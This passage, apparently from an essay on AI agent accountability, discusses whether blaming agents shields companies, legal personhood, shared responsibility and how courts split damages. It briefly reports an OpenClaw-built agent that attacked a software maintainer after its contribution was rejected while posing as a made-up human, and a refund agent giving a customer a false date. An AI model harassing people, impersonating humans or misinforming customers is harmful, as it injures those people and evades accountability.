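Calling an agent responsible may help the companies behind it avoid responsibility themselves. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, note that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse, and that some organisations present AI as independent of human influence to protect themselves. They discuss an agent, built with the open-source system OpenClaw, that attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The agent used a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Blaming the agent would have left the maintainer with no one to hold to account.

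Legal personhood alone would not solve this problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, such as Roman associations, companies, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can find, question, prosecute and replace these people. An AI agent can act without any such person, so Rajagopalan thinks the law should focus on enforcement rather than status.

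The usual reply to the shielding objection is that responsibility can be shared. If a manager orders a clerk to lie, the clerk's guilt does not reduce the manager's. List holds that people can be responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. He also draws a comparison with parents, who are not normally responsible for what their adult children do, and developers could use this to deny responsibility. But parents do not sell their adult children's services or write their instructions, and cannot retrain them. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that recognising agents as a new kind of actor makes it clearer what developers are doing, and so what they owe to others.

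Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places responsibility further along the chain, holding whoever accepts an output responsible for accepting it. An agent's owner therefore has ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the service at all. This gives the retailer good reason to check what its model writes, but it is much less fair to the customer, who had no reason to doubt a date that came from the shop. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada argued that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

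Sharing moral responsibility can leave the victim with less compensation, because courts often divide damages by percentages that must add up to 100. If a court assigned 90 per cent of the fault to the refund agent, and the agent had no money or insurance, the customer would recover only 40 of her 400 euros. Legislators can prevent this by leaving agents out of the division, or by making the retailer liable to her for the full amount and letting it recover part from the developer. Tests of whether the lie depends more on the model or on the retailer's wording would then matter mostly in the dispute between the retailer and the developer.
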